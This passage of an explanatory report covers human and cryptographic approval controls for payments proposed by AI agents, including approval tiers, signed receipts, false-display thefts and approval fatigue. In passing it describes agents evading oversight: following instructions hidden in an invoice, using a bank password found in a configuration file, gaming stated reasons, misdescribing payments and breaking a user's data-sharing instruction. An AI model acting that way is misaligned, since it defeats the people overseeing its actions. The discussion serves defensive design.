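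The same reasoning applies to attacks. If thefts are unrelated, the theft of two approvers' phones is much less likely than the theft of one, but one malicious update to an app that every approver uses could compromise all their phones at once.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Some of the best evidence on whether a second person catches mistakes comes from hospitals. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them, particularly in children's wards, where doses often depend on weight.

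In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded whether a second nurse checked each dose and how. A reviewer who didn't know about the checks then compared their observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

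Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses largely complied, but hardly ever independently:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 millilitres, can you check it?"

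For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a useful reduction or with none. Where the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 0.71 times as high, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the check prevented errors, because nurses who choose to check may be more careful in other ways or may pick the doses where a check helps most.

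Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reached a similarly cautious conclusion in an earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. They found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

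These results show that a rule requiring two people can achieve over 90% compliance without producing the independence that the arithmetic assumes. They don't show that a second check is useless, because Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks and couldn't say much about how well independent checking works. Giving a child medicine also differs from approving a wire, and the nurses weren't guarding against fraud. But payment approvers are at least as likely to receive a primed request, such as "Please approve the attached supplier payment", which includes the answer the second person is expected to give.

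### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that mistakenly sent out hundreds of millions of dollars (*In Re*, US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2022).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day it was supposed to send the lenders some interest. The easiest way to do this in its loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, and to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank.

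The software sent payments out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, as described in Citibank's manual. The person who entered the transaction filled in only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure for such transactions, with a maker, a checker and an approver. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The maker emailed the checker that the principal was going there. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed and passed it to the approver, a senior manager, with a note that the principal was "set to Wash". The bank then paid out the full principal with its own money, three years before the loan was due.

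Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in deep financial trouble, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so full repayment was a windfall. A district court allowed the lenders to keep the money, but the Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022, more than two years after the transfer.

If three people each independently missed 5% of mistakes, all three would miss the same mistake about once in 8,000 times. That figure hardly applies here, because the three shared one false belief about the software. Much like the nurses, the checker and the approver also received primed requests, which stated the conclusion each was supposed to verify. The checker had also told the maker to start the job, and both worked for the same outside contractor.

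Better signatures would have made no difference, because the problem was in what had been entered. Three device signoffs over the exact contents of every field would have been excellent evidence that three people approved the transaction as entered.

It might have helped the approvers to compare the total about to leave the bank with the amount Revlon had sent Citibank, which covered only the interest. They would have seen a gap of hundreds of millions of dollars, even if they knew nothing about the three fields. A payment service could make this comparison automatically and show both totals to every approver.

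The case shows that a third approval adds little when all three people rely on the same belief. One case isn't enough to estimate how often a three-person check fails, since nobody reports the mistakes that such checks catch.

### When each approver relies on the other

A second approver can also make the first one less careful, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Chen may skim the wire because the treasurer will look at it too, and the treasurer may assume Chen has already checked the account.

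The classic experiment is Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and then heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it. The size of the effect may not carry over to approvals, because a frightened student is in a very different position from a controller whose name will be on the record. Schrock nevertheless warns that extra approvers can do harm if no member of the group feels decisive.

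Two approvers can be worse than one if each becomes less careful because the other is also checking. In the example, one careful approver lets through 5% of bad requests. Two approvers with independent errors do worse than that only if each lets through more than about 22%, since 0.224² ≈ 0.05. If 30% of their errors are shared, the break-even point falls to about 13.5%, so the benefit disappears if each becomes nearly three times as careless. That seems quite possible for someone who approves dozens of payments a day.

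The usual reply is that good design can prevent much of this. A company can give each approver a specific job and separate information, and have them decide without seeing each other's answers. Similarly, before certain missile tests, the Air Force requires a two-person team that took no part in preparing the launch site to physically inspect it, including the disconnected ignition cable and the safety pins. The inspectors can't assume somebody else will check, because they are the last to look.

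Dividing the work removes the second check. If Chen checks only the account and the treasurer checks only the amount, each feels fully responsible, but only one person has checked each detail. It's better for both to verify the most important details, using different sources. Chen could compare the account number with the signed contract, while the treasurer phones the supplier on a number the company already had. A false invoice would then have to pass two unrelated checks.

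Independent review also conflicts with one of Schrock's recommendations. Schrock suggests that when people approve a high-value action in sequence, each should see what the earlier approvers decided, partly because a dishonest approval service could show Chen and the treasurer different descriptions of the same wire. The hospital and Citibank evidence suggests that seeing an earlier "yes" may weaken the next check. A company could avoid most of the conflict by showing every approver the same facts about the wire and revealing the earlier decisions only after the new approver has recorded a provisional answer. If the answers differ, the approvers can discuss why before anyone signs.

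There is less direct evidence that these remedies work than that they are needed. The hospital study observed too few independent checks to test them, and the Air Force's rules are evidence of what a cautious organisation does, but not of how many errors it prevents. Companies can look for warning signs, and Schrock recommends tracking how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse. If the treasurer has approved 600 wires, always within ten seconds of Chen and never with a refusal, the treasurer's approval is probably a formality, which leaves the company with only one real approver.

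## Checking the tier instead of trusting the label

Suppose the approval service sends the payment service a record that labels Jordan Chen's approval "device-approved". The label doesn't prove that Chen approved on a device, because whoever wrote the record could have entered it whether Chen used a fingerprint, clicked a button or did nothing.

The party that writes the field often gains from a higher tier. An agent gets its payment released, a vendor can sell software approval as device signoff, and a company can show its insurer better controls than it has. The label can also be wrong by accident, for instance if a developer set it during testing and forgot to change it. In the manifest draft, Schrock therefore forbids verifiers to rely on a self-asserted assurance value. A verifier must be able to check for itself that the approval covers this action and meets the required tier.

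A signed label can still be false, because a software key on Chen's laptop can sign the words "device-approved". In the receipt format that Schrock defines, the label is a field called "key_class", which is outside the data Chen signs. Anyone who handles the record on its way to the payment service could therefore change "B" (a software key) to "A" (a device key) without invalidating the signature.

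The agent can also supply claims about itself, such as its reason for requesting approval. Chen's signature covers that reason, but this shows only that the reason was part of what Chen signed. Schrock forbids policies from skipping an approver or relaxing a threshold because of the stated reason. Otherwise, an agent could learn which reasons get its payments through more easily.

### Working out the tier

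Schrock's receipts draft sets out an eleven-step check that decides whether a set of approvals meets a policy. The shorter version below uses the same kinds of evidence to work out a tier. For each action, the payment service should:

1. Recompute the action hash from the wire it is about to send, and compare it with the hash in every approval.
2. Verify each signature with a key from a directory it already trusts. A key that arrives only in the record doesn't count.
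3. Grade each valid signature. It is a device signoff if the enrolment evidence shows a device-held key and the signed WebAuthn data reports a PIN or biometric check. Otherwise it is software approval.
4. Test the quorum conditions on the device signoffs, using its own policy for who may approve and how many must.
5. Derive the highest tier that the evidence supports.
6. Compare that tier with the floor from its own policy.

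The rule for the fifth step is:

| Verified evidence | Tier |
|---|---|
| Device signoffs that meet the quorum conditions | 3 |
| At least one device signoff by an eligible approver | 2 |
| Only software approval by an eligible approver | 1 |
| None of these | 0 |

The evidence is strong enough if its tier is at or above the floor. The label does not affect the calculation. A click in a workflow tool does not carry Chen's signature, so it can reach tier 1 only if the payment service trusts the tool's server. The checks on audience, expiry and earlier use apply at every tier.

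The service also has to read the record strictly. JSON text can contain the same name twice, so a record could give the amount first as 2400.00 and then as 2400000.00. The program that checks the approval may keep the first value while the program that sends the money keeps the second. Schrock requires verifiers to reject records with duplicate names.

### Three records for one wire

The floor for Chen's $2,400,000 wire is 3, a quorum of two device signoffs. Here are three records that the payment service might receive for it:

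| Label on the record | What the service can verify | Tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device signoff | One signature by Chen's software key | 1 | Refuse |
| Quorum | One device signoff by Chen | 2 | Refuse |
| Quorum | Device signoffs by Chen and the treasurer | 3 | Satisfied |

Chen's software key produced a valid signature that was labelled as device signoff, but the directory lists the key as a software key and the record contains no WebAuthn data. A more careful forger would add that data, since software can set the "user verified" flag itself. Only the enrolment evidence would then show that the key never belonged to a device.

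The same record would be enough for a payment that requires only software approval, because the evidence supports tier 1. Someone should still find out who wrote the false label.

In this case, the action requires two device signoffs but has only Chen's, which is genuine. The data Chen signed includes a "required_approvals" field, which the approval service fills in. A dishonest service could write 1 there, and Chen's signature would then cover the wrong number. The payment service avoids this by taking the number from its own policy. In the quorum draft, Schrock requires it to get the whole quorum policy from an authenticated source outside the record.

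An attacker with one valid signoff may try to combine it with another from a different attempt at the same action. Suppose Chen signs for the wire, the company abandons that attempt, and the treasurer then signs in a new attempt for the same wire. Both signatures are valid and cover the same action hash. To prevent this, Schrock has the payment service, or another component it trusts, issue a random identifier for each attempt. The approval service may not choose the identifier. Every approver in an attempt signs the same identifier, so signatures from different attempts can't form a quorum.

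Chen and the treasurer both sign within the time limit, so the quorum is valid and the evidence reaches tier 3. An unsigned form in the record for the finance director, the third person on the list, wouldn't invalidate the quorum, because the policy requires any two of the three. Schrock requires a test for this case, since a programmer could mistakenly demand a signature on every form and turn a 2-of-3 rule into a 3-of-3 rule.

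### When information is missing

Schrock's check has three possible results. "Satisfied" means the evidence meets the policy. "Refuse" means something is definitely wrong, such as a different amount or too few approvers. "Indeterminate" means the service couldn't finish a required check, for example because the directory was unreachable.

The payment service must not release the money when a check is indeterminate, because an attacker can often cause that result. Suppose a thief has Chen's phone and PIN, and Chen has reported the theft. Checking the list of revoked keys would stop the thief, unless the service treats a key as valid when it can't reach the list. In that case, the thief only has to flood the list's server with traffic. Schrock (2026), in *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts*, applies the same rule to other failures, including a policy service that times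 out and a reply that the software doesn't recognise.

A refusal and an indeterminate result both hold up the wire transfer. After a refusal, someone has to correct the request or collect better evidence. After an indeterminate result, the service can finish the check when the directory is available again, and Chen doesn't have to sign again unless the approval has expired.

Not every missing item matters. Let "low" be the tier that the completed checks support, and "high" the tier that the evidence would support if all the unfinished checks passed. Then:

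- If floor ≤ low, the result is satisfied.
- If floor > high, the result is refuse.
- If low < floor ≤ high, the result is indeterminate.

Suppose only Chen has signed and the service can't reach the revocation list. Chen's key may have been revoked, so the approval's tier could be as low as 0 or as high as 2. The service can refuse the $2,400,000 wire immediately, because even if Chen's key is valid, there is still no second approver. For a $12,000 payment with a floor of 2, the service has to wait until it can check the list.

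If the directory is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a company that makes 2,000 large payments a year can expect about two of them to be delayed. That seems a minor problem for payments, but it could be unacceptable for an action that prevents harm, such as shutting down a failing machine. Schrock says that actions for which availability matters more than safety don't belong behind this kind of check. A company would then need a separate emergency procedure for them.

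### The directory behind the keys

The calculation depends on the approver directory, where the payment service looks up who owns each key. In Schrock's design, each entry holds an approver's identifier, public key, key class and roles, and the key's validity period.

The directory is a Merkle tree. The company hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, and signs it. The record needs only about ten intermediate hashes to show that Chen's entry is among 1,000 others, so the payment service can check the entry without downloading the directory.

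Schrock's rule is that the company, not the vendor, should control the directory's signing key. If only the vendor signs the directory, verifiers must therefore treat every approval that relies on it as the vendor's own statement. In the calculation above, this caps the tier at 1, so even two flawless device signoffs would not release Chen's wire.

A key class in a properly signed directory is still a label, though the company now writes it instead of the approval vendor. Schrock recommends capturing attestation at enrolment but doesn't require it, so an entry may read "A" with no evidence about the hardware. A bank that relies on a customer's directory has good reason to ask for the attestation and, if there is none, to treat the key as a software key. Schrock designed the wider architecture for cases like this, where the party relying on a record may not trust either organisation that produced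 it.

The quorum conditions can't detect one person enrolled under two names with two devices, so the enrolment process has to. If the company enrolled Chen again as deputy treasurer after a change of surname, Chen could satisfy a 2-of-3 quorum alone. Comparing the directory with payroll records would probably reveal the duplicate enrolment.

*Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (Schrock, 2026) adds that verifying a signature doesn't show whether the key's owner had authority for the action. The payment service must also check that Chen may approve wires, and up to what amount. If an approver delegates authority, the receipts draft limits the delegate to actions that the approver delegated and is also allowed to take. A treasurer who may approve $5 million could let an assistant approve supplier payments up to $50,000. If the treasurer's own limit later fell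 to $20,000, the assistant's limit would fall to $20,000 too.

An offline check can't reveal a later revocation, so Schrock forbids software makers to say that such a check shows a receipt is "currently valid". The payment service needs a current copy of the directory. If it refreshes its copy hourly, a thief could use Chen's phone for up to an hour after Chen reports the theft.

### Asking for stronger evidence

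When the tier is too low, the payment service needs a way to tell the agent's software what is missing. Web services already do something similar for logins. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) describes the method and is published as RFC 9470, an IETF proposed standard.

The service rejects the request with HTTP status code 401 and the error "insufficient_user_authentication". It can list the kinds of login it accepts in "acr_values" and set the maximum time since the user last logged in with "max_age". The application then sends the user back to the login provider, gets a new token and repeats the request. If Chen logged in at 09:00, a "max_age" of 300 seconds would force a new login before a wire transfer at 17:24. An agent can't avoid this by renewing the token, because renewal doesn't change the recorded login time.

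Bertocci and Campbell warn that "step up" is a metaphor and doesn't imply an absolute ranking of login methods. The service lists what it will accept. This is a sensible approach for approvals too, because "class A" already has so many meanings.

A fresh login still isn't approval of a particular wire. Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto*, proposed a reply with status code 403 that could ask for the missing transaction details, but their draft expired in December 2025. A newer draft deals with the single transaction more directly. In the design by Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, the exchange would go as follows:

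1. The agent asks the payment service to make a payment.
2. The payment service returns a signed challenge that describes the payment and gives it a transaction number.
3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the user's application, which sends it to an authorization server.
4. The server checks the challenge, obtains any approval it considers necessary and issues a token with the same transaction number.
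5. The agent repeats its request with the token, and the payment service compares the token with the payment.

The agent carries the messages but can't rewrite them. If it describes a £5,000 payment as a £50 one, the application and the server must ignore that description and use the signed challenge. The server may narrow the authorization requested in the challenge but not broaden it. In the draft's example, the challenge lasts five minutes and the token lasts two minutes.

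This approach is better at matching an approval to a transaction than at proving a tier. Rosomakho and colleagues allow an automated policy to act as the approving party, and the token doesn't have to identify who approved or how. A payment service that requires a quorum would still need the signatures, or an authorization server it trusts to check them. Schrock intends receipts to serve as evidence in exchanges like this one.

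The manifest uses status code 428, which means a required condition is missing. In Schrock's payment example, the service rejects the call with a "Receipt-Required" header, and the agent retries with a receipt no more than 900 seconds old. The example requires the format "EP-RECEIPT-v1". According to the August receipts draft, that name belongs to an older, generic format, and software must not apply the receipts check based on that name alone. A company that copied the July example could therefore be requesting the wrong evidence.

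Attackers can also issue false requests. A fake manifest could trick an agent into sending Chen's receipt to the attacker's server, revealing Chen's identity and details of the wire. Schrock advises agents to present receipts only to the site whose manifest they have authenticated. Bertocci and Campbell point out that a challenge can itself leak information, because if a service demands stronger logins from some users, an observer may learn whose accounts are worth attacking.

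### Using up an approval

The payment service's record of used approvals has to cover every place where someone could present one.

If the payment service runs in two data centres, each with its own record, an attacker who sends the same approval to both at once could get both to pay. Schrock's June draft on enforcement points described an authorization as usable at most once "globally". The August receipts draft makes the weaker but more accurate claim that single use holds among systems that share one record. Schrock also considers a record inadequate if it is kept only in a program's working memory, since a restart would erase it.

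If a quorum needs any two of four people and all four sign, their signatures can be split into two valid pairs. Chen and the treasurer could release the wire once, and the other two could release it again. A service that recorded only the individual signatures would not catch this, because no signature is used twice. Schrock prevents it by requiring the service to mark the shared attempt identifier as used. The second pair carries the same identifier, so it fails.

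The service must also prevent changes between the check and the payment. If it verifies the wire and then reads the account number again from a database, an attacker could alter the number in between. It should verify, mark the approval as used and commit to the exact payment in one indivisible step.

The service can still crash between marking the approval as used and paying. If it marked the approval first, the company has to investigate or ask for a new one. If it paid first, it might pay again after restarting. For a wire, marking the approval first is safer. A timeout from the bank is harder to handle, since the money may already have gone. Schrock forbids blind retries in such cases. The service should ask the bank what happened to the first payment before sending another.

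### Where the check runs

Even a perfect check gives no protection if the agent can bypass it. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements. In the strongest, the system that carries out the action checks the evidence itself and refuses to act if it is insufficient. In the second, software between the agent and that system (middleware) does the checking. In the weakest, the action goes ahead regardless and the receipt is used only for audit.

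Suppose middleware checks Chen's wire and then passes it to the bank with the company's password. The check stops an agent that makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in an invoice, but not someone who can change the middleware's code or an agent that finds the bank password in a configuration file. If the bank's own system checked the signatures, neither the altered middleware nor the stolen password would be enough to send a wire. The bank's administrators could still bypass the check, but far fewer people could do that.

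Most companies can't change their bank's software, so middleware may be the best they can do. They should then keep the bank password where only the middleware can use it, and test whether the agent can reach the bank any other way.

Schrock requires software to declare its arrangement in a field called "enforcement_class", and calls exaggerating it the most common overclaim in this area. But the declaration is itself a label, and a receipt can't show that there was no other route to the bank. The enforcement draft also defines an "observe" mode for trials, in which the software records what it would have blocked but doesn't block anything. An auditor who overlooks the mode could mistake a trial for a working control.

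The manifest is a partial remedy, because a service can list the tests it passes and outsiders can repeat them. One test, "software_on_classA_refused", covers the first of the three records above. An auditor can submit a software-level receipt for an action that needs a device signoff and check whether the service refuses it. The result is much better evidence than the declaration, though it covers only the routes the auditor knows about.

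### What the proofs and tests cover

Schrock has also checked parts of the design with three modelling tools, TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin. Each tests whether any sequence of events in a simplified description of the system could break a stated rule.

The models of the approval process support several rules in this section, including single use and the ban on approving one's own request. A Tamarin model combines two device approvals with revocation, single use and execution, and all ten of its stated properties hold. Schrock also removed safeguards to test whether the tool would find the resulting attacks. It found a way to replay a receipt when single use was removed, and a way to use an outdated approval registry when the version check was removed. These results show that the model can detect at least some real attacks.

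The results are narrower than "formally verified" might suggest. The Tamarin work on quorums covers only a fixed 2-of-2 rule. It treats signatures as unbreakable and leaves out WebAuthn's internals, record parsing, and collusion. The models also don't yet cover the approver directory or the link between the WebAuthn challenge and the data Chen signs, which the device tier depends on.

The failed ordering chain from the previous section shows that a proof can cover the wrong property. In August, Schrock reported that an Alloy model proved the chain had no loops or branches. That did not establish who had signed first, which was what users cared about. A month later, Schrock withdrew the claim that the chain showed signing order.

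The main quorum test suite has 11 cases. A verifier must accept two and reject nine, such as one key enrolled under two names. Schrock has since added others, including chains signed in reverse. The eleven-step check in the receipts draft has 27 cases, but only one program implements it, and the same project wrote both. The outside developer's program passed 164 cases in July, and the test collection has grown since.

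The software has gaps in the parts that the tier calculation relies on. Schrock acknowledges that the company's own software does not yet lower the grade of approvals from a vendor-signed directory, check the limits on delegated authority, or write the "enforcement_class" field. The rule against duplicate names in a record has tests, but the test program applies the rule before passing the data to the verifier, so a company that installs only the verifier has to apply it itself.

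Anyone adopting this software should therefore try to break it before relying on it. They could test it with a directory signed only by the vendor, a record that gives the amount twice, and a software key with forged WebAuthn data. None of these should get the $2,400,000 wire released.

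## What the approver saw, understood and meant

A payment service can run every check correctly and still release a wire that the approver, Jordan Chen, never saw. Chen reads the details on the approval page, but the phone signs a challenge without having to display what it authorizes. If the page shows one wire and the phone signs for another, the signature is still valid.

### Two thefts with correct-looking screens

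Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform, lost more than $50 million through this gap on 16 October 2024. Some outside estimates put the loss as high as $58 million. According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen*, the thieves obtained signatures from the devices of at least three developers, all long-standing contributors. They worked in different places and used hardware wallets, small devices that hold signing keys. Their screens displayed legitimate transactions while they signed malicious ones, and the only signs of trouble were minor glitches and error messages.

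Four months later, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion. Ben Zhou, its chief executive, and two other executives had to sign off on what looked like a routine transfer between accounts, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times. They reviewed it in Safe{Wallet}, web software that collects the signatures, and signed with Ledger hardware wallets.

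CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises what Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the theft. All the signers saw the correct address and transaction data, on a page with a genuine web address. The data that reached the Ledger was different, and signing it gave the thieves control of the wallet. Zhou, who signed last, said he hadn't checked the details on the Ledger's screen. The deception came through Safe's systems, and Bybit (2025) announced six days after the theft that outside investigators had found no sign of a compromise in its own.

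Three people made valid signatures with keys in separate hardware, which is more than the example policy requires for Chen's $2,400,000 wire. The signatures failed as a safeguard because every signer relied on a false display. A fourth signer reading the same page would probably have signed too.

One explanation is that the signers were careless. Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device. But the security company Trail of Bits writes in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) that the crucial differences were the destination address and a technical setting that had changed from 0 to 1, and that most users would have found the changed setting nearly impossible to notice. Both explanations seem partly right. The signers should have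 looked at the Ledger, but a company can't rely on a check that demands expert knowledge of raw transaction data.

### Building the display from the signed data

The signing program should generate its display from the data it is about to sign, as Schrock requires. If it shows the agent's summary instead, Chen may read "monthly payment to our packaging supplier" and sign something else.

This rule can be hard to follow. Schrock's example of a wire transfer protects sensitive details by including a hash of the beneficiary's account number instead of the number itself. A display built strictly from that data could show Chen the amount but not the account number. The signing program would have to get the account number from somewhere else, hash it and confirm that the result matches the hash in the data before showing the number to Chen.

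*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that the source of the displayed text mattered greatly and that a second device added nothing measurable. The approvers in the study were simulated people and language models. If the findings also hold for real approvers, a company with a limited budget should fix the source of the text before buying more hardware.

A second screen helps only if it gets its information independently. If Chen's laptop and phone both load the approval page from the same server, a false page will look the same on both. Trail of Bits describes a more rigorous check for cryptocurrency:

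1. The signer confirms on the main computer that the transaction does what it should.
2. The signer compares the transaction's hash on that computer with the hash on the hardware wallet.
3. The signer decodes the transaction on another computer and checks that its hash and contents match the intended action.

This takes several minutes, and Trail of Bits says that few people, if any, do it routinely. A company could get much of the benefit with less work by having the payment service contact Chen directly before it releases a large wire. The service would copy the amount and account into its message from the wire it is about to send, so a false approval page couldn't change them. Chen would still have to read the message, preferably on a different device.

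### A hash of the text

The text on the screen can also be part of what Chen signs, as in Thallapelly's OASNT proposal. In Schrock's optional scheme, the signing program puts a hash of the text in the authorization context's "display_hash" field, and the payment service can check the hash against the action.

If the company's policy requires this evidence, the payment service must reject the approval when the evidence is missing, doesn't match the action, or comes from a source the service has no reason to trust. In one version, the signing program adds its own signature, made with a key the service already knows, so that the service can check the source.

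The display hash is useful in a dispute about wording. Suppose Chen says the prompt named the supplier but didn't give an account number. An auditor who has the text can check that its hash matches the one Chen signed, then see whether it includes an account number.

Schrock's scheme has the same weakness as OASNT, since a dishonest program can hash text that it never shows. The display hash is therefore good evidence of what the program showed only if the program was honest, which the hash does little to prove.

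### Devices with their own screens

A trusted display comes closer to solving the problem. A hardware wallet has a simple screen that websites can't modify, and its software does little except keep keys and sign transactions. Malware on the user's computer would need to exploit a flaw in the wallet to falsify what the screen shows.

The Bybit signers had such devices, but a small device often can't interpret a transaction. It may show only a hash or a long string of digits, so the owner signs without being able to understand the data, which the industry calls blind signing. The Ethereum standard EIP-712 gives each piece of data a labelled field. Bybit's transaction used that format, but the result was still too technical for a person to check.

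A newer format, EIP-7730, lets the developers of a service publish a file that specifies how wallets should display each kind of transaction. In an example from Trail of Bits, the wallet displays four long numbers as an offer to swap 0.5 ETH for at least 800 USDC (both cryptocurrencies) before a stated time. The wallet still signs the original data, but its owner can now read the terms.

This makes the file's author and reviewer part of the security system. If the file omits the recipient, the screen will too, however secure it is. In August 2025, Ledger's security team was reviewing submissions for accuracy and misleading terms. Coverage is another weakness, because a wallet can't display an explanation of a service that has no file. The earlier approach, which required a special Ledger app for each service, had produced fewer than 200 apps by June 2025, many of them simple wallets.

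Chen's wire is a much easier case. The amount, currency, payee and account number fit on a small screen, and a controller can compare them with an invoice. A permissions change is harder because a short role name such as "billing administrator" may hide dozens of powers. The keys also need suitable hardware. A typical USB security key has no screen, and a phone has a good screen but runs far more software than a hardware wallet. For a company that often sends multimillion-dollar wires, a dedicated signing device with its own screen seems worth the inconvenience.

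### When a truthful screen isn't enough

Even a truthful display can leave out the reason an approver should refuse. Suppose an agent changed a supplier's account number last week because of a fraudulent email, and now proposes an ordinary payment to that supplier. The screen can show the correct amount, the supplier's name and the account number on file, but the payment will still go to a thief.

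*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the earlier steps matter to reviewers. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

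The researchers assigned 80 people to four approval screens, 20 to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, of which six broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
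| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was associated with fewer unsafe approvals, though people also rejected slightly more legitimate requests and found the two fullest screens more demanding. There is weaker evidence that organising the same facts better helps. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 cases with each of these two screens.

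Based on a rough comparison of these figures, a company that shows its approvers one vague sentence should improve the screen before it adds an approver. If two people used the short description and made independent mistakes, both would approve an unsafe request about 30% of the time (0.55²) and a legitimate one 84% of the time, spending roughly 33 seconds between them. One person with the best screen approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones in about the same time.

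The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and half of their requests were unsafe. A real approver sees far fewer bad requests and may pay less attention. The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis. For these reasons, the study is more useful for suggesting which designs to try than for predicting Chen's error rate.

### Habituation

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* covers research in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) used brain scans to study how responses to security warnings weaken with repetition.

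A new design may not restore people's attention if it looks familiar. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may already be habituated to a warning they have never seen, because they have seen similar ones. If Chen's prompt for a $2,400,000 wire looks like the prompt for logging in to email, Chen may treat it the same way. Giving high-risk approvals a different layout takes little work, but the layout may stop standing out if the company uses it for everything.

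Warnings can still have some effect. In two laboratory experiments in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, anti-fraud warnings made people slower to complete mobile payments. The delay was greatest when the risk was moderate. This suggests that the warnings interrupted people's routine, but it doesn't show that people would catch a fraudulent payment.

### How often people say yes to coding agents

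Coding agents provide the largest published figures on approval habits because they prompt for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

Neither number shows how carefully people read. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. To measure attention, someone has to know which commands the reviewer should have refused.

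Anthropic's August article includes a test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not that it was measuring their approvals. They refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

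The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to Chen. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a shell command is harder to judge than an amount and an account number. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated alternative to manual approval. But the testers missed about 86%, far above the 5% miss rate used earlier to illustrate quorums. If two such people reviewed each request and made independent mistakes, both would approve a dangerous one about 75% of the time.

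Many users turn approval prompts off altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. Experience seems to change how people supervise. In usage data discussed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Among new users, about 20% of sessions are fully auto-approved, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

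*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine command, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. These are reports of things going wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes damage. They suggest that fatigue and poor displays reinforce each other, since people have less reason to read prompts they can't understand.

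### Repeated requests and persuasive ones

Someone who has stolen a password can exploit fatigue by triggering login prompts on the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends number matching for organisations that can't yet use phishing-resistant logins. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the phone. A person who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't just tap "approve" to stop the prompts.

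Microsoft reports that number matching combined with context about the login eliminated these attacks in the live customer environments it studied. This evidence is stronger than what supports most approval advice, although Microsoft was assessing its own product.

The method is harder to apply to an agent's payments because Chen may have no second screen to compare, as with CIBA's binding message. The approval page could instead ask Chen to enter the last four digits of the account from the signed contract, without displaying them. This would force a comparison with an independent source, though nobody seems to have tested whether it catches more fraud.

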